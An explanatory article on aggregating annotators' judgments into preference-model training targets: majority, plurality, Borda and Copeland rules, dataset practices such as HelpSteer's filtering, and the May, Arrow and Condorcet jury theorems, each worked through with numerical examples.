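# Majority-vote and maximalist aggregation of human feedback in preference modelling, and how it fails

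## How human judgments become training targets

Developers usually build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text from a very large body of writing, then adjust its behaviour using people's judgments about which of its answers they prefer. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People who judge the same answers often disagree, but the training procedure usually needs one target per comparison. A common way to get one is to take a vote and keep the winner. Rules that give the whole target to the best-supported answer or ordering can be called "maximalist", though the word has no settled technical meaning. Majority voting is the most familiar of these rules. There are serious arguments for it, but an obvious drawback is that a view held by 49% of the judges can leave no trace in the result.

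Disagreement among annotators can be lost at several steps between their judgments and the model trained on them, and voting is only one of those steps.

### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Annotators supply the judgments. Some are crowdworkers or hired specialists, and some are ordinary users of a chatbot. In a comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer, often adding how much better it is. In a rating, the annotator scores each answer separately, for example for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In a ranking, the annotator puts several answers to one prompt in order from best to worst. One annotator's ranking is called an ordering, and all the annotators' orderings for a prompt make up its profile.

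Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because an ordering of K answers contains a verdict on all K(K−1)/2 pairs. An annotator who ranks A above B above C has judged that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

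Those comparisons overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging over them. The averaging also keeps a prompt with nine answers from outweighing a prompt with four, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

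Feedback collection does not yield the complete set of ballots that voting theory tends to assume. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings. In the standard theoretical election, every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. In feedback collection, the possible answers are endless, each annotator sees a small sample of them, and there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which answers. The result also has to be a way of scoring new answers that no annotator has seen, not just a winner.

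### Fitting a preference model

That scoring is the job of a second model, the preference model (more often called a reward model), which learns to predict the annotators' choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Most projects connect these numbers to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, write the chance that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ as

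$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance each, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Each training record names a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. The loss for that record, which training tries to make small on average, is

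$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the preference model scores the recorded winner 1 point higher than the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower. The formula doesn't account for how many people chose the winner or how sure they were.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on annotators' ratings rather than comparisons, minimising the squared error of its predictions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons that annotators had made alongside those ratings, and used them to test the two approaches on the same prompts and answers. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the rating-based model scored 93.0 and the plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength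 of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") raised its score to 92.7. The gaps are small, but the weighted loss counts a "much better" label three times as much as a "slightly better" one, so it matters how a project arrives at a single strength when its annotators gave several.

Once the preference model is ready, developers use its scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out an optional extra term, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

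$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the language model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term penalizes π for drifting from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the language model tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons.

### Three places to settle a disagreement

Suppose five annotators compare answers A and B, and three choose A. The two judgments for B can lose their influence at three points.

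The first is the merging of annotators' answers into a label, before any training. A hard label names one winner. Here it names A, and the record looks exactly like one on which all five annotators agreed. A soft label records the shares instead, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Writing d for A's lead over B in score, the loss on the soft label is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-d)$$

With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means A's lead d is about 0.41. With the hard label, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so only the other data and the practical limits of training keep A's lead from growing.

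If the builders of the dataset skip the merging, they can enter all five comparisons as separate records. These are pooled labels. The preference model then meets A beating B three times and losing twice, and the average loss over the five records is the same expression as for the soft label, with the same best lead of 0.41. The fitting now settles the disagreement. A model with one score per answer can represent a narrow lead, but it has no way to represent two camps. (With many answers in play, fitting pooled labels amounts to a voting rule in its own right.)

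A minority preference that survives in the labels and the scores can still nearly disappear at the last step, when the language model is trained against those scores. The careful preference model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Suppose the starting model produces only A and B, equally often. Under the objective above, the best policy then produces A and B in the ratio 1.5^(1/β) to 1. That is 60% A when β = 1, which matches the annotators, but about 98% A when β = 0.1.

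In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat merging conflicting annotations and choosing a training objective as two separate collective decisions, and they observe that a small number of people currently make most decisions of this kind. One reason these decisions got little attention, according to Dai and Fleisig, is that RLHF research concentrated almost entirely on generalising from known preferences to new answers, which is sensible only if annotators do not meaningfully disagree.

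### What dataset builders do

Many preference datasets have one annotator per comparison, so no explicit vote takes place. Xiao and colleagues describe this as the usual case. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four annotations per comparison and keeps one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". The evidence comes mostly from public datasets, because companies disclose little. Wang and colleagues noted in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta said only that it had used over a million binary comparisons for its Llama 2 model.

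Some recent datasets take each judgment from a single person. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of web pages. In each, a real user gives two hidden models a task and votes for one of the results. That vote is the label, and the dataset leaves out ties. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations with participants from many countries, assigns one participant to each conversation. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that, as a result, no two people ever rate the same item.

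When only one annotator judges a comparison, the record can't show whether other people would disagree or whether the same person would choose differently another time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The sample is small and covers one kind of task (how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user), but it suggests that a single hard label can be a fairly unreliable record of even one person's view.

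When several annotators see each item, a vote is common. MultiPref, the dataset that *ResponseRank* draws on, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two domain experts, and its official two-way label comes from a majority vote. An even number of voters can split evenly, and annotators could also call a tie, which they did in about 26% of the annotations that *ResponseRank* examined. Jha compared the experts' majority label with the crowdworkers' majority label and found that the two labels had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

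In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, several people independently ranked the same replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes merging their rankings with "ranked pairs", an election method that works through the pairwise results from strongest to weakest.

Other projects discard items on which people disagree. *SpeechCritic* (2026), on judging synthetic speech, collected three annotations for most comparisons, used the majority label, and excluded comparisons without a strict majority. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three annotators label each item and discarded 15% of instances for conflicting preferences. *MER 2026* (2026), which describes an emotion recognition contest, used a stricter rule for its test set. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs of video descriptions, and the organisers kept only the 380 with consensus. Of the two datasets they offered for training, one has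 574 items with majority-voted labels and the other has 2,096 items with a single annotator each, which suggests that using more annotators per item limits how many items can be labelled. A test set filtered this way can show whether a preference model gets the easy cases right, but not what it does when people are divided.

### The HelpSteer procedure

NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. Its successor, HelpSteer2, filtered ratings by agreement rather than using a plain vote or average. Wang and colleagues obtained ratings from three annotators and added two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than 2 points. Together with other quality checks, these steps excluded about half of all annotations from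 the final dataset.

HelpSteer2-Preference applied a similar procedure to comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers. They took the three most similar annotations, dropped the item if these spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their mean to the nearest whole number. They also left out of training any item whose rounded mean was zero. The first filter removed 10% of tasks, and the second removed 22% of samples. The first two rows below are the paper's own examples, and the third is an invented 3–2 split.

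| Annotations | Majority vote | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | Response 1 | Mean −0.33, rounds to 0, not used in training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | Tie | Closest three are −1, 2, 3, which span 4 points: dropped |
| 2, 2, 2, −3, −3 | Response 2 | Closest three are 2, 2, 2: label 2 |

In the third row, the five annotations average exactly zero. Two people thought response 1 was much better, but the label records a clear preference for response 2.

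The procedure uses a mean and a filter, but every label that survives has the direction a majority vote would have given it. If three annotations point in different directions and span no more than 2 points, they must be a mix of −1s and 1s. Their mean is a third of a point above or below zero, which rounds to zero, so the item is dropped. Every comparison that reaches training based on three annotations therefore has all three pointing the same way, and since no item has more than five annotators, those three are a majority.

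The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same steps. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, covering general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. The released data include the items that round to zero, but the team did not train reward models on them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 100% of HelpSteer3's non-tied labels agreed in direction with the annotations that had formed them. This fits the arithmetic, but it is not an independent check on the labels because it reuses those annotations.

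Agreement figures for preference datasets depend on which annotations are counted. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raw annotations scored 0.489. Removing outliers and items with widely spread scores raised this to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. The last two figures describe only the items and opinions that remained, so the first is the better guide to how far the annotators agreed.

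Whether the filtering is a good idea depends on why annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wide spread of judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference could mean that the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. The procedure treats both cases alike, so it improves the data when it discards a judgment from someone who overlooked a factual error, but removes a real preference when annotators wanted different things from an answer.

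### Who keeps the separate answers

Outsiders can revisit these choices only if the dataset includes each annotator's answer. According to Jha, HelpSteer2 provides merged scores without annotator identities, and few datasets keep separate labels from several annotators per item. MultiPref keeps them, and HelpSteer3 includes individual annotations alongside the overall label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can later build soft labels from such data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) did so by counting each annotator as one vote, which on one dataset gave shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

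Some widely used datasets contain no human ratings. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the ratings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several datasets against an independent reward model and found that the model's preferences often conflicted with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels and with labels derived from HelpSteer's mean scores. This does not establish whether the labels or the reward model were wrong, since the reward model was also trained on labels.

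Some developers have a practical reason to prefer data without conflicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and machine annotation, reports that when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to rely on spurious features such as text formatting. The team therefore wrote out what each pair's preference was about and avoided conflicting pairs. They also asked whether a single reward model can capture such diverse human preferences.

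## Plurality, majority and other rules for choosing one target

A developer who settles conflicting judgments with a vote also has to choose a counting rule. The common rules agree when there are only two answers, but with three or more they can pick different winners from the same rankings. The winner can even be an answer that most annotators ranked last.

### How each rule counts

Suppose several annotators have each ranked the same answers to a prompt. Under plurality, the answer that the most annotators rank first wins, even if fewer than half rank it first. The rest of each ranking has no effect.

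A project can also run a plurality vote over whole rankings. Each complete ranking counts as one option, and the ranking that the most annotators gave becomes the target. Two annotators who differ only in the order of the last two answers count as supporting different options.

Pairwise majority compares the answers two at a time. If n(X, Y), the number of annotators who rank X above Y, is more than half of the total number of annotators N, X is labelled the preferred answer for that pair. Dataset builders usually mean this when they describe a majority vote, since most feedback comes as comparisons between two answers. An answer that beats every other answer this way is called a Condorcet winner, and one that loses to every other answer is called a Condorcet loser.

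Supermajority filtering labels a pair only if the share of annotators who agree reaches a fixed threshold above one half, such as two-thirds, and discards the other pairs. The emotion recognition contest that kept only test items with consensus used a threshold of 100%.

The Copeland rule and the Borda count both turn the pairwise counts into a score for each answer:

$$\text{Copeland}(X) = \text{the number of answers } Y \text{ with } n(X,Y) > N/2$$

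$$\text{Borda}(X) = \sum_{Y \neq X} n(X,Y)$$

An answer's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head contests it wins, and its Borda score is the number of votes it collects across all those contests. A 51–49 win and a 100–0 win each add one to a Copeland score, but they add 51 and 100 to a Borda score. For this reason, the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* also calls the Borda score a "soft Copeland score". With three answers, the Borda formula gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place.

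Both forms of plurality are maximalist, and so is pairwise majority, because the best-supported option takes the whole target. A supermajority filter is maximalist on the pairs it keeps. Copeland is a mixed case. It gives every answer a score, but it builds those scores from winner-take-all verdicts and ignores the margins. Borda is not maximalist, since every annotator's full ordering moves the scores. (A project that then recorded only the Borda winner would still be discarding everything else at the last step.)

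Maximal lotteries and the "minimaximalist" training method have names similar to maximalist aggregation, but neither is a winner-take-all rule. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers, chosen so that people prefer an answer drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery does put all its probability on that answer. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes maximal lotteries as a probabilistic extension of Condorcet's idea. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls its training method minimalist because it needs no reward model, and maximalist because it handles many kinds of preference, including inconsistent ones. The method searches for a "Minimax Winner", another name for a maximal lottery.

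### Three blocs, three possible winners

Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers from best to worst. 40 rank them A > B > C, 35 rank them C > B > A, and 25 rank them B > C > A. The table shows how many annotators rank each row's answer above each column's, and the resulting scores.

| Answer | Above A | Above B | Above C | First choices | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
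| B | 60 | – | 65 | 25 | 2 | 125 |
| C | 60 | 35 | – | 35 | 1 | 95 |

Plurality picks A, which has the most first choices. But the other 60 annotators all put A last, so A loses 40–60 to both B and C, making it the Condorcet loser. B has the fewest first choices but is the Condorcet winner, beating A 60–40 and C 65–35. Pairwise majority, Copeland and Borda all give the ordering B, C, A.

The most common ordering is A, B, C, with 40 supporters. It contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs by placing A above B and C. A supermajority filter would discard all three pairs at a two-thirds threshold but keep them all at 60%.

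Even C can win under instant runoff, which some countries use for elections. This rule removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Here B is eliminated, its 25 ballots go to C, and C beats A 60–40.

Plurality makes sense here if people care only about getting their favourite answer, because choosing A satisfies 40 of them, more than any other choice would. But it ignores whether the other 60 regard A as a close second or as the worst answer available. It also requires knowing how many people rank each answer first, and many projects don't have that data. Pairwise counts are enough to compute majority, Copeland and Borda results, but not first-choice totals.

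### Two blocs, 51 to 49

Suppose 51 annotators rank three options in the order A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A has 51 first choices and beats both B and C by 51–49. Everyone prefers B to C. Plurality, pairwise majority and Copeland all put A first, and the most common ordering is A, B, C.

The Borda count picks B. A gets two points from each of the 51 annotators in the larger bloc and none from the other 49, for a total of 102. B gets one point from each of the 51 and two from each of the 49, for a total of 149. C gets 49 points.

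Replacing A with B moves 51 people down one place, from their first choice to their second, and 49 people up two places, from their last choice to their first. Borda ranks B above A because it adds up the places, and the 98 gained outweigh the 51 lost. Majority voting favours A because it counts people, and 51 prefer A while 49 prefer B.

Either answer is open to objection. Borda violates what Xiao and colleagues call majority consistency, the requirement that an answer ranked first by more than half the annotators come first overall. Rankings may also be a poor measure of how much people care, since the orderings would look the same if the 51 found B unacceptable and the 49 barely distinguished the three answers. On the other hand, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe Borda as favouring compromise answers over ones that a narrow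 majority supports. They also report the usual complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A supermajority filter discards comparisons on which too few annotators agree, rather than choosing a label for them. With a two-thirds threshold, it keeps the unanimous label for B over C and discards both comparisons involving A, so the remaining data contain no information about A, the only answer on which the two blocs disagree.

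### Near-identical answers

A well-known weakness of plurality is vote-splitting. Suppose a user describes a symptom, and 60 of 100 annotators want the model to recommend seeing a doctor, while 40 want it to suggest a home remedy. With one answer of each kind, the doctor answer wins 60–40. But if there are two doctor answers that say much the same thing, the 60 annotators might split 32–28 between them, and the home remedy would win with 40 first choices.

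If those 40 annotators all rank the two doctor answers in the same order, the most common ordering also has the home remedy first. Pairwise majority avoids this problem because each doctor answer beats the home remedy 60–40.

Language models easily produce this situation. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model answering a prompt tends to concentrate on a few kinds of response, so one substantive answer can appear in many paraphrases. Near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies, which are easy to merge, and the number of near-copies has little to do with what people want.

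Borda can fail in the opposite direction, because extra copies can help an answer win. In the two-bloc example, B and C are adjacent in every ordering, so C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 51 points to 49, but adding C makes B win by 149 to 102. Although no one's preference between A and B has changed, B gains 100 points for ranking above its paraphrase, while A gains 51.

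A plurality vote over whole orderings works poorly when there are many answers, even if none are paraphrases of each other. Five answers have 120 possible orderings, and nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, have 362,880. If 40 annotators ranked nine answers independently and at random, the chance that any two orderings matched would be less than 1%. Real annotators agree more than that, but the most common ordering can easily be one that only two of the 40 chose. The rule works only for short lists or for annotators who fall into a few clear groups.

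### When majorities go in a circle

Pairwise majority can also contradict itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the standard example. One third of the annotators rank A, B, C, one third rank B, C, A, and one third rank C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Every annotator is perfectly consistent, but the majority labels go in a circle. (Cycles can also arise in the choices of a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is right.)

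A preference model can't reproduce majority labels that form a cycle. It gives each answer one number, and A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if there is no cycle and no pair is exactly tied, there are scores that agree with the majority on every pair.

Soft labels do not solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why, using the same two-thirds majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a difference in reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would therefore have to add up to about 2.08, but the differences between three fixed rewards around a cycle always add up to zero.

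Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely cycles become as the answers multiply. They start with annotators who rank the answers completely at random. With three such annotators, any given trio of answers has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If there are n answers, they can be divided into ⌊n/3⌋ separate trios (that is, n/3 rounded down) whose chances are independent, so

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - \left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$$

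This lower bound is 5.6% for three answers, about 16% for nine and about 85% for a hundred. The true figures for nine and a hundred are higher because the bound excludes overlapping trios.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random rankings are an unrealistic assumption, so they extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each answer a weight. An annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next answer, with chances proportional to the weights of the answers left. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially as answers are added. The speed depends on the number of annotators and the spread of the weights, and it can be slow. With three annotators and three answers, one of which has ten times the weight of each of the others, the chance of a cycle is about 0.3%, compared with 5.6% for random rankings.

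Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences, but the Luce result supports a weaker claim. In the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers X to Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a preference model with enough data could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because only a few people vote on each pair, and chance reverses the majority in some close contests. Asking more people would remove many of these cycles, but not the one in the three-way example, which comes from three groups that want different things.

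The best answer can also lie outside a cycle. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. Copeland and any other rule that selects Condorcet winners would pick the fourth answer. But in the same models, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls toward zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

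If the leading answers do form a cycle, the result depends heavily on the method for breaking it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8. Copeland gives all three the same score, while three other methods in common use each pick a different winner. Borda orders the options C > B > A, and instant runoff orders them A > B > C. Ranked pairs, the method OpenAssistant used, sets aside the narrowest victory (A over B) and returns B > C > A.

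It is unclear how much this matters for existing preference data. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing annotators among the six orderings of three answers produced a cycle. The simulation assumed that every division was equally likely, which may not be true of real groups of annotators. A dataset with one annotator per comparison, or with few comparisons per prompt, usually won't show whether the majority preferences behind it are cyclic.

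### Ties

Ties are rare in large elections but common on small panels. If 60% of all potential annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, four annotators chosen at random will split 2–2 about 35% of the time. An odd number of annotators prevents ties between two answers, provided nobody can abstain. With three answers, three annotators can still produce a plurality tie if each has a different favourite. Copeland scores can tie even when every pair has a clear winner, but only if there is a cycle.

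Theoretical work often sets ties aside. Xiao and colleagues, for example, assume strict preferences and note that ties can be broken arbitrarily. Breaking them arbitrarily is harmless for many proofs but can matter a lot in training. Swamy and colleagues describe a population split evenly between two options. A small fitting error gives one option a slightly higher score, and training the language model then magnifies that lead, which leaves half the population dissatisfied. Choosing one label by coin toss would deliberately create the same imbalance. A soft label of 0.5 for each option at least keeps the tie in the data.

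### May's theorem

The main formal argument for majority voting applies to exactly two options. In 1952 Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets the following conditions:

- It returns a result for every possible set of votes, and that result is A, B or a tie.
- It treats all voters alike (anonymity).
- It treats both options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
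- If A is winning or tied and one voter moves from B to A, A wins outright (positive responsiveness).

The proof can be illustrated with five annotators, three of whom choose A and two B. By anonymity, only the count matters. If a rule returned B or a tie for this 3–2 vote, then by neutrality it would return A or a tie when A had two votes and B had three. If one of B's three supporters then switched to A, positive responsiveness would require A to win outright. But this switch produces the original 3–2 vote, for which we assumed the rule returned B or a tie, so the rule must pick A. Larger majorities follow by switching more voters to A, and an even split must be a tie because neutrality rules out favouring either side.

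This argument is strong if one accepts the conditions, which are reasonable in many annotation projects, but each can be challenged. Anonymity means that a doctor's vote on a medical question counts the same as anyone else's. Neutrality rules out favouring the safer answer when the vote is close. Positive responsiveness rules out supermajority filtering, because under a two-thirds threshold a vote that moves from 50–50 to 51–49 still produces no label.

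May's theorem covers only rules that return A, B or a tie, and of its conditions this one matters most for training targets. It excludes a soft label such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. It also excludes random draws, such as keeping one annotator's label and discarding the rest, even though these treat annotators and answers alike. The theorem therefore supports majority voting when a winner has to be chosen, but it gives no reason to think that a training target should be a single winner.

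With three answers, the argument fails in two ways. First, a majority vote on each pair still meets May's conditions, but the results can form a cycle. Second, similar conditions no longer single out one rule for picking an answer from the full orderings. For example, Borda's rule awards 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, while an alternative awards 10, 1 and 0. Both treat all annotators equally and all answers equally, and under both an answer gains points whenever someone moves it up. With only two answers, both reduce to a majority vote. Yet in the three-bloc example Borda picks B, while the alternative picks A, with 400 points to C's 375 and B's 325.

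### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual orderings of three or more options into one collective ordering. As Conitzer and colleagues summarise his conditions, the rule must work for any combination of individual orderings and produce a complete ordering without cycles. If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ordering must too. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order A and B, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

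Every rule in this section lacks at least one desirable property. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, since each label depends only on votes about that pair, but it can produce cycles. Borda and Copeland avoid cycles by scoring each option, but An and colleagues list both as failing independence. The two-bloc example shows how Borda fails. If the 49 annotators in the smaller bloc change their ordering from B, C, A to B, A, C, no annotator's preference between A and B changes. But A's score rises from 102 to 151 while B's stays at 149, so the collective order of A and B reverses.

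A defender of Borda can argue that this is not a defect, because ranking C between B and A is evidence of a stronger preference for B over A. Stanford's chapter describes a weaker version of independence that Borda does satisfy, under which the result may also depend on how many options lie between A and B in each ordering. This defence is less convincing for language models than for elections, because another sample of answers could have put something else, or nothing, between B and A.

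Arrow's theorem applies to Borda, Copeland and the other rules as much as to majority voting, so it doesn't reveal a flaw particular to majority voting or give a reason to prefer the others. It also doesn't show that combining preferences is hopeless, as people sometimes assume. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a workable rule has to relax independence, which leaves many methods to compare on their merits.

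The theorem also concerns all possible profiles, many of which cause no trouble. Suppose three answers differ mainly in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Nobody then ranks the medium answer last, and majority preferences can't form a cycle. If the number of annotators is odd, the median annotator's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Both the three-bloc and the two-bloc examples fit this pattern, with B in the middle, which is why pairwise majority gives a consistent ordering in each. In the cyclic example every answer is someone's last choice, so no arrangement of the answers along a line makes the preferences single-peaked.

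Arrow's framework uses only the order in which people rank things. Ratings of how strongly people feel fall outside it only if one person's "much better" means about the same as another's. His conditions also do not depend on whether an answer is correct. This does not matter for questions of taste, but annotators also judge facts, code and arithmetic, where a voting rule can be tested by how often it produces the right answer.

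## When a majority of annotators is likely to be right

The case for majority labels is strongest when only one answer is right, as when annotators decide which of two answers gives the correct dose of a medicine. If they disagree because of individual mistakes, and different people make different mistakes, a vote will usually cancel these out. The losing votes are then errors, and the training data is better without them.

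### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave this idea a precise form in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem covers a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. Its premises are:

- One option is correct, however the group votes.
- Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is right (independence).
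- Every voter has the same chance p of being right, and p is above one half (competence).

Under these premises, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the chance approaches 100% as the group grows. (The theorem counts only odd-sized groups, which can't tie.) For n voters,

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k that makes a majority, of the chance that exactly k annotators are right. If five annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, that four are right 36.0%, and that all five are right 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that further.

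| Annotators | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, under these premises, no way of turning votes into a label makes fewer errors than majority vote if both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. By Bayes' rule, a vote from an annotator who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is correct by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Opposing votes cancel, so the answer with more votes is always more likely to be correct.

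The same calculation shows what a hard label leaves out. A 5–0 vote gives odds of about 69 to 1, which is a 98.6% chance of being right. In a 3–2 vote, only one vote remains after the others cancel, so the chance is 70%, no better than asking one person. With these annotators, 44% of items would split 3–2. The majority is still the best guess on those items, but their labels look just as reliable as the unanimous ones. (The share of votes is not itself the chance of being right: 3–2 and 9–6 are both 60% majorities, but the second is right 92.7% of the time.)

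### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotation projects can easily violate independence, even if the annotators never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who judge separately still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, which usually makes their errors coincide. Annotators all work from the same guidelines and read the same two answers, and a fluent but wrong answer can mislead most of them at once.

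*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard model of this problem, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. In annotation, the leader might be a misleading example in the guidelines or a researcher who answers questions in a group chat.

Suppose a leader and five annotators are each right 70% of the time when judging independently, but each annotator copies the leader's answer 40% of the time. Each annotator then has an 82% chance of being right when the leader is right and a 42% chance when the leader is wrong. The five-person majority is right 77.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% if the annotators always judged independently. Hiring many more annotators would not help, because a very large panel would be right exactly when the leader was, so its accuracy would be 70%, the same as one annotator's.

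The correlation in this example is quite small. Karge shows that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of following the leader, which here is 0.16. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a related formula for the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of n correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

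where γ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence, which matters for projects that keep only items everyone agrees on. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one item in 20 million. The rate rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and to about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

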